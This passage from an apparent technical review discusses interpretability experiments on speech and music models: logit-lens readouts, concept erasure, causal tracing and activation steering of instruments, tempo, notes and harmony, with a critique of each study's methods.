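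In a version of Llama 3.2 with 28 layers, the logit lens mostly gave speech codes up to layer 2, text from there to about layer 25, and speech codes again at the end. For about 62 percent of spoken words, the correct written word was among the lens's top ten candidates at some layer and moment during the word. This criterion is generous because it checks many layers and moments per word, but other words of similar frequency met it much less often. Linear probes and a comparison with the model's own vectors for written words gave consistent results.

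The text sometimes changed as the speaker went on. "Kingdom" first appeared as "king", and "Pakistan" as "pack". After the spoken words "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the lens showed "London", although the speaker had not said it.

This behaviour depended on training. The researchers' own Llama model started from a trained text model, and one third of its training sequences were mixed. It reached 49 percent on the same measure. Without mixed sequences it reached 4 percent, and without the trained text model it reached 2 percent. With five sixths mixed sequences it reached 3 percent. Models with more recoverable text tended to score higher on factual knowledge when tested through speech, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Sternberg and colleagues point out that these results don't show that the models use the text-like states.

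In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) intervened on Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, two models that answer in text. While the models ran, Billa used LEACE to remove the directions in nine layers that best predicted the transcript. Accuracy fell to almost zero on every task. Removing the same number of random directions had a much smaller effect on tasks that depend only on the words. Ultravox's accuracy at classifying news topics, for example, fell from 82.9 to 0.0 percent when Billa removed the transcript directions, and to 78.9 percent when Billa removed random ones.

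The size of the collapse makes it harder to interpret. Guessing would be right about half the time on the task with only two answers, positive and negative, so an accuracy of zero means the models had stopped giving usable answers. The edit also applied to the words they were generating, so it may have damaged their ability to write as well as their representation of the speech. Applying the same edit to written questions would separate these two effects.

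In a second, more informative experiment, Billa used the logit lens to read text from layer 31 of Ultravox and gave that text to a separate copy of the same language model. On news topics, the copy gave nearly the same answers as Ultravox, although only 34 percent of the recovered tokens appeared in the transcript. When judging whether reviews were positive or negative, the copy was right 51 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for Ultravox. A few keywords can identify a news topic, but the sentiment of a review can depend on one "not". The readable text is therefore only part of what Ultravox uses.

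Prosody showed the opposite pattern in Billa's tests. Pitch and energy remained partly decodable in the last layers of both models, but removing their directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy on emotions only from 40.8 to 37.7 percent. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy fell further, from 43.5 to 25.5 percent, but removing 159 random directions lowered it to 19.1 percent, so its emotion answers may be sensitive to almost any disturbance.

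### Recalling facts from speech

If speech passes through text-like states, a model might recall facts in the same place for spoken and written questions. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, using SpiritLM, which adds speech codes to the text model Llama 2. They gave the model prompts such as "The capital of Italy is" as text and as synthetic speech. They added noise to the subject, "Italy", then restored one internal state at a time and measured how much the probability of "Rome" recovered.

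With written prompts, SpiritLM behaved almost exactly like the original text model. Restoring activations at the subject's positions had a strong effect, especially in the middle feed-forward modules, and so did restoring them at the last position in the upper layers. With spoken prompts, the effects were much weaker and more spread out, although some remained around the subject. Modica and colleagues conclude that the recall mechanism carries over only partly from text to speech.

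The weaker effects for speech may have simpler causes. A spoken name usually takes up more positions than a written one. Restoring one speech code leaves the others noisy, so each restoration recovers less probability even if the model retrieves the fact in the same way. The measure is also a raw difference in probability, so if SpiritLM gives "Rome" a lower probability when the question is spoken, every effect will be smaller. Restoring the whole spoken name at once and dividing by the total loss of probability would make the speech and text results comparable.

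### An influence that one patch does not reproduce

Irrelevant sound can also change a model's answers. In *Selective Listening*, Sun, Xu and Dou (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Omni written multiple-choice questions with and without an unrelated environmental sound. On 14,042 questions, accuracy was 67.4 percent without the sound and 67.6 percent with it, but 16.1 percent of the answers changed, with about as many improving as getting worse.

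The researchers report that patching a single internal state did not consistently reproduce this influence, though they give no figures. Differences between the tasks may explain the contrast with the emotion experiments. When a model names an emotion in one word, a single late state largely determines the answer. In the timing tests on written questions, responses averaged nearly 90 tokens, so the sound could affect the reasoning at many points before the model chose an option.

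Reducing the output of layer 26 of the 32-layer audio encoder to a quarter of its normal size lowered the share of changed answers from 16.1 to 12.6 percent. Sun and colleagues call this late part of the encoder a control point and leave it at full strength when the instruction asks about the audio. The same reduction raised the word error rate in transcription from 17.7 to 98.6 percent. The edit therefore weakens almost everything the language model receives from the recording, so it can't show where irrelevant sound begins to affect the answer.

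## Interventions in music generators

Music generators turn their internal states into sound, so researchers can check an intervention by listening to the result. Most of these interventions start from a text prompt or labelled clips, and this choice affects what researchers locate.

### Patching the text prompt in diffusion models

In *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that control musical concepts in three text-to-music diffusion models. ACE-Step and Stable Audio Open are transformers that each have 24 cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the model. AudioLDM2 has 64 such layers in a U-Net, a network that shrinks its internal representation of the clip and then expands it.

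The researchers took captions from MusicCaps, a collection of music clips with written descriptions, and changed the words for one concept to make pairs. In one pair, the violin playing a droning melody became a trumpet. Other pairs contrasted female and male voices, slow and fast tempos, happy and sad moods, or reggae and metal. There were about 230 pairs per concept, and the models generated music from each pair with eight random starting points.

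In a cross-attention layer, the model compares each frame of the music with a key vector for every word in the prompt. The better the match, the more of that word's value vector it adds to the frame. Staniszewski and colleagues stored the keys and values from the violin prompt, ran the model on the trumpet prompt, and replaced the keys and values in one layer with the stored ones. They then measured how similar the resulting clip was to the concept name "violin", using a model that compares audio with text:

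impact = (patched − trumpet) / (violin − trumpet)

Here "violin" and "trumpet" are the similarities when every layer receives the named prompt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the similarity is 0.50 with the violin prompt, 0.10 with the trumpet prompt, and 0.30 with the trumpet prompt and layer 8 patched. The impact of layer 8 is then 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5. This could mean that half the clips now contain a clear violin, or that all of them sound vaguely like one. The paper says the score lies between 0 and 1, but the formula allows values outside that range. If patching lowered the similarity to 0.05, the impact would be −0.125.

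The table shows the layers with an average impact of at least 0.10.

| Model | Layers | Average impact |
|---|---|---|
| ACE-Step | 7, 8 | 0.29, 0.49 |
| Stable Audio Open | 12, 13, 14 | 0.22, 0.51, 0.12 |
| AudioLDM2 | 45, 46, 51 | 0.33, 0.15, 0.36 |

For AudioLDM2, the paper describes the region as layers 45 to 51, although layers 47 and 48 fall below even a threshold of 0.05. The result for ACE-Step is more stable. Any threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 selects layers 7 and 8, and 34 prompt pairs per concept were enough to find them.

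Within each model, largely the same layers controlled voices, tempo, mood, instruments and genres. Staniszewski and colleagues call this a semantic bottleneck and contrast it with image generators, where earlier studies found largely separate layers for different kinds of concept. Those studies used different models and concepts, so the contrast may not come from a difference between sound and images.

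### Where the prompt enters, or where the music is represented

The model computes keys and values from the prompt alone. Replacing them in layer 8 is therefore the same as giving layer 8 the violin prompt and every other layer the trumpet prompt. The patch transfers nothing from the music the model was generating in the violin run.

A high impact score shows that instructions from the text prompt enter the model mainly at that layer. Later self-attention and feed-forward modules may produce the violin sound itself, a possibility the researchers left for future work. A shared entry point would also explain why such different concepts depend on the same layers, because a layer that passes on the prompt can pass on any instruction in it.

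The patch can't locate a concept in time either. It applies the same keys and values to every frame of the clip at every denoising step, so the result doesn't show at which step, or in which part of the clip, the model determines the instrument.

Some of the overlap between concepts may come from the prompts. The words that marked a caption as fast included "energetic" and "lively", which also describe a mood. But this wording can't explain why instruments and vocal gender depend on the same layers as tempo.

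The scores also depend on the model used to evaluate the audio. Staniszewski and colleagues used CLAP for vocal gender and a text-matching version of MuQ for everything else. To check these models, they steered ACE-Step at a range of strengths and compared the average CLAP and MuQ scores with independent measurements. The correlations were at least 0.98 for mood and tempo, and 0.97 for vocal gender with CLAP.

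These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that rise steadily with steering strength will correlate strongly. The independent measure of mood was also the brightness of the sound, which isn't the same as cheerfulness. In *Genre Controlled Music Generation via Activation Steering* (Joe, Harshith and colleagues, 2025), CLAP's average score for jazz unexpectedly fell from 0.35 to 0.26 when the researchers switched from electronic music to jazz by prompting MusicGen for smooth jazz with a saxophone.

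### Steering only the selected layers

Staniszewski and colleagues also tested whether the selected layers are good places to steer. They ran the model on pairs of prompts such as "a song, with piano" and "a song", averaged each layer's cross-attention output over all frames, and took the difference between the two averages. During generation, they added the same difference to every frame, though it could vary between denoising steps.

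Their main score measures how much the target concept increases for a given amount of change to the rest of the clip. The table gives the average over piano, tempo, mood and female vocals, with MuQ as the judge. Scores are best compared within a row.

| Model | Steering all layers | Selected layers only | All other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM2 | 0.149 | 0.406 | 0.031 |
| Stable Audio Open | 0.310 | 0.334 | 0.158 |
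| ACE-Step | 0.055 | 0.083 | 0.021 |

Steering the selected layers alone did best on average in all three models, though the gain in Stable Audio Open was small. The paper concludes that the other layers can't introduce a concept on their own. This is true of piano in ACE-Step, where the other 22 layers scored −0.008 and the selected two scored 0.141. But mood has no clear bottleneck, since the other layers scored 0.036 and the selected two only 0.049. In Stable Audio Open, the other layers reached about half the score of the selected ones.

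On a larger set of nine concepts in ACE-Step, restricting this method to layers 7 and 8 raised its score from 0.075 to 0.104. The same restriction lowered the score of Concept Sliders, which fine-tunes a small set of extra weights for each concept, from 0.086 to 0.068. The best layers for adding a direction are therefore not the best for every kind of change.

The researchers also ran a listening study with 32 sessions and 1,279 ratings, covering piano, female vocals and tempo. Listeners rated how well each clip took on the concept without losing its musical identity. They rated the version steered at the selected layers higher in 47 percent of comparisons and the version steered at all layers higher in 15 percent, with the rest tied. The two versions were close for most methods in how gradually the music changed with steering strength. The study didn't include mood, the concept for which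 the choice of layers mattered least in ACE-Step.

A concept can be easy to detect in one layer but easier to change in another. AUSteer, another steering method, selects the individual numbers in the layers' vectors that rise or fall most consistently with a concept. For piano, 59 percent of its selections were in layer 22 and only 2.4 percent were in layers 7 and 8. It scored 0.049 when it could choose from any layer and 0.102 when the researchers restricted it to layers 7 and 8. For violin, restricting it raised the score from 0.032 to 0.104. Layer 22 evidently contains a reliable sign of whether the prompt mentions a piano, but changing that sign does little to add piano to the music. For tempo, AUSteer scored slightly better without the restriction, at 0.092 against 0.080, and nearly half of its selections were already in layers 7 and 8.

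### Tempo and timbre in MusicGen

MusicGen generates one time step after another, so an intervention at one moment affects everything that follows. In *Activation Patching for Interpretable Steering in Music Generation*, Facchiano, Strano and colleagues (2025) steered the tempo and brightness of its output. They had GPT-o1 write 100 prompts each for fast, slow, bright and dark music, averaged MusicGen's states at the end of the prompts for each kind, and used the difference between the averages for opposite kinds as a steering direction. Despite the paper's title, they didn't copy states between runs.

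Directions from layers 10 to 18 worked best and were similar to one another. For the final test, the researchers added either the tempo direction from layer 16 or the brightness direction from layer 10 to every layer at every time step. On 50 new prompts, the average tempo rose from 135 to 176 beats per minute with the "fast" direction and fell to 86 with the "slow" one. The spectral centroid, the energy-weighted average frequency of the sound, rose from 1,799 to 2,161 hertz for "bright" and fell to 1,077 for "dark". Audio quality deteriorated sharply above a strength of about 1.5.

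The main results come from changing every layer. The useful directions came from layers 10 to 18, but the results don't show that the model controls tempo there. Later work sometimes treats the intervention as localized. *Latent Space Disentanglement via Activation Steering for Interpretable Attribute Control* (2026), for example, cites it as confirming that localized interventions work.

The tempo direction may also contain more than tempo. Its slow prompts include a "calm" guitar tune with a "soothing vibe", and its fast prompts include a "lively" one with an "uplifting vibe". The direction could represent how energetic the music is, with tempo changing as a result. It is still useful for steering, but it isn't evidence that the model represents tempo separately.

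Joe and colleagues chose the layer of the small MusicGen model where genre was easiest to decode and added the weights of a genre probe there. They asked 24 listeners to choose the better blend of two genres, and the listeners preferred steered clips to prompted ones in 60 to 81 percent of trials, depending on the genres and the listeners' training. However, the prompts in the paper describe only the target genre, so the comparison favoured steering.

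### Adding instruments through attention heads

Each attention layer has several heads, which collect information from earlier time steps in parallel. The large MusicGen has 32 heads in each of its 48 layers, or 1,536 in total. In *SMITIN*, Koo, Wichern and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on every head to detect drums, bass, guitar or piano. They used recordings with separate instrument tracks, so they could compare mixes with and without a given instrument. Accuracy varied widely among heads in the same layer, which a probe on the whole layer would not have shown.

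To add an instrument, the researchers pushed the heads' outputs in the direction their probes had learned. Heads with more accurate probes got a stronger push:

weight = ((accuracy − lowest accuracy) / (highest accuracy − lowest accuracy))³

A head halfway between the worst and the best gets a weight of 0.5³, or 0.125, so the intervention concentrates on the heads where the instrument is easiest to decode. This assumes that those heads are also good places to control the instrument.

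Intervening constantly made the music change too abruptly, so Koo and colleagues intervened only at every fifth time step, or ten times a second. They also used the 16 best probes to check whether the instrument was already present. They stopped intervening when the probes' median prediction exceeded a threshold and resumed if it later fell below that threshold.

The table shows results for continuing a three-second clip that lacked the instrument. Success is the share of time steps at which the probes detected the instrument. Similarity measures how well the continuation matched the original clip.

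| Method | Success | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.4% | 0.916 |
| Text prompt to add the instrument | 12.8% | 0.900 |
| Constant intervention | 49.9% | 0.896 |
| Monitored intervention | 23.3% | 0.913 |

The success rates are measured with the same kind of probes that supplied the steering directions, so an intervention could raise the success rate without adding an audible instrument. Koo and colleagues compared the success rates for continuations with what listeners heard, and found a correlation of 0.76 for drums but only 0.32 for piano. Constant intervention reached 85 percent success for piano, far more than for drums, but the piano figure in particular may not reflect what a listener would hear.

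### Notes, chords and progressions

Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, tried to control finer musical detail in the large MusicGen. A recursive feature machine is a probe that also learns which directions in a layer matter most to its predictions. For each training clip, it computes the gradient g, which shows how the prediction would change with each number in the layer's vector. It then averages these gradients in the form

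M = average of g·gᵀ

The leading direction of M is the one along which the prediction is most sensitive. Suppose two clips have the gradients (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Each contributes a 4 to the top-left entry of M and zeros elsewhere, so the leading direction is (1, 0). Averaging the gradients themselves would miss this direction because they cancel to zero. The method stretches the data along the sensitive directions, retrains the probe and repeats this 15 times.

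Zhao and colleagues trained these probes on the synthetic SynTheory clips, averaging each layer's vectors over time. They then added the leading direction to the model's states as it generated music:

new state = state + strength × layer weight × schedule(t) × direction

The layer weight is larger where the probe is more accurate, and the schedule can vary the strength over time. The first experiments used a constant schedule and applied the push at a random 30 percent of time steps to limit damage to the sound. The table compares how well probes identified each concept in SynTheory clips with how often that concept appeared in the music under the strongest steering.

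| Concept | Guessing | Decoded from SynTheory | Found in steered music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 8.3% | 85.0% | 82.4% |
| Chord quality | 25.0% | 98.4% | 34.4% |
| Time signatures | 12.5% | 90.0% | 24.5% |
| Intervals | 8.3% | 97.5% | 22.3% |
| Scales | 14.3% | 95.6% | 17.6% |
| Chord progressions | 5.3% | 94.3% | 11.4% |

Notes were the hardest of these concepts to decode but by far the easiest to steer. The paper's headline figure for notes is an increase from 23 percent with the weakest steering to 82 percent.

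Probes trained on synthetic clips may fail on real-sounding music, which would make steering look less effective than it was. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured notes and chords directly from the sound. The target note was the strongest pitch class in 66 percent of clips, and the target chord quality was the one a separate chord recognizer detected most often in 35 percent. These results agree closely enough with the probes to show that steering worked better for notes than for chords.

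The study also varied the number of steered layers. Steering the four layers with the best probes produced the target in 40 percent of clips, steering 16 layers produced it in 94 percent, and steering all 48 produced it in 96 percent. The distance from ordinary MusicGen output rose from 0.11 with four layers to 0.35 with 16 and 0.60 with 48. These results look unlike the two-layer bottleneck in ACE-Step, but each added layer also increased the total steering strength, which a fair comparison would keep constant.

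### Why a constant direction doesn't produce a progression

A violin can play throughout a clip, so steering towards "violin" at every time step is correct. A chord progression needs steering that changes over time, because constant steering towards all its chords at once would not specify their order. It would be the same for C–G–Am–F as for C–F–Am–G.

MusicGen's layers contain information about chord order, but a direction based on it may represent the chords played so far, in which case adding it wouldn't specify the next chord. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a related cause is averaging over time, which discards the order that progressions depend on.

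Musical keys support this explanation, since a piece can stay in one key throughout. In a separate test with directions learned from real music, 15 percent of clips were in the target key with the weakest steering and 62 percent with the strongest. The strongest steering also made the music match its text prompt less well.

Changing the steering strength over time partly achieves a progression. Zhao and colleagues faded one note out and another in over 1,500 time steps, or 30 seconds, and the probe's estimates for the two notes crossed over as planned. The estimates also followed rising, falling and wave-shaped schedules. The probe's input came from layer 37, so if the researchers recorded that input during the steered run, each curve may partly reflect the added direction itself.

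Steering a progression this way would require a separate direction for each chord and a schedule that follows the beat of the generated music rather than fixed times. At 120 beats per minute, a bar of four beats lasts 100 frames. If the generated music runs at 125 beats per minute instead, a bar lasts 96 frames, and after eight bars a schedule fixed at 120 is 32 frames late, or 0.64 seconds, which is more than a full beat.

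Feedback can adjust an intervention's strength as the music develops, as in the monitoring by Koo and colleagues. *Closing the Loop* (Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues, 2026) applied a feedback controller to a model that generates written notes. The controller steers through a sparse autoencoder that keeps only its most active features, so a weak push on a feature can fall below the cutoff and have no effect. To overcome this, the controller adds up the remaining error over successive steps until the push is strong enough to pass the cutoff. This produced smooth changes in pitch and note duration with less intervention than a constant push.

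### Harmony in a model of written notes

Models of written music avoid the alignment problem because their input already divides time into notes. *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable* examines Aria, a transformer that represents each note by its pitch, starting time and duration. The test pieces were Bach chorales, cut off just before a phrase reached its home chord. In C major, the last chord before the cut would typically be G major (G, B, D), which leads listeners to expect a C major chord.

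The researchers lowered the B to B flat, which changes G major to G minor. The two versions differ in a single note and line up exactly, which is hard to achieve with recordings. In major-key chorales, the change reduced the share of continuations that reached the home chord from 87.5 to 51.4 percent.

Next, they copied the state at the last position from the altered version into the original, one layer at a time. They counted how often the first new note belonged to the altered version's next chord rather than the original's, excluding notes that fitted both or neither. Copying at layers 0 to 5 had little effect, but an effect appeared around layer 6 and grew through the later layers. They interpret this as harmonic computation developing through the network.

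Some of that growth is unavoidable because the model predicts the next note from the final state at the last position. Copying that state at the top of the network reproduces the altered version's prediction whatever the other positions contain. The start of the effect is more informative, since it suggests that information about the altered note begins to reach the last position around layer 6. The harmony may already have been represented at earlier positions, which the experiment didn't patch.

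The researchers steered the model by adding the difference between the weights of two probe classes, such as C major and C minor, at every position, including the newly generated notes. Without steering, 81 percent of continuations reached the home chord. Steering towards the relative minor (A minor for C major) made 32 percent resolve to that key's home chord instead. A constant direction works here because the key applies to the whole passage, while the model itself determines when the final chord arrives.

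Pushing towards the parallel minor (C minor in this example) worked even better. Adding the direction at layer 12 alone made the music resolve towards the target key in 76 of 118 cases, whereas pushing towards the relative minor required several layers. C major and A minor use the same seven notes, and the key probe often confused such pairs. C major and C minor differ in several notes, so the model may separate them more clearly.

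Steering towards "minor" in general was less effective, although probes can decode major versus minor from earlier layers than they can decode the key. It reduced the number of resolutions to the home chord from 110 to 58, but the other continuations were scattered over many chords, probably because "minor" without a home note doesn't specify a chord. The same may apply to chord quality in MusicGen, since a direction for "minor chord" averaged over all 12 roots doesn't specify which notes to play.
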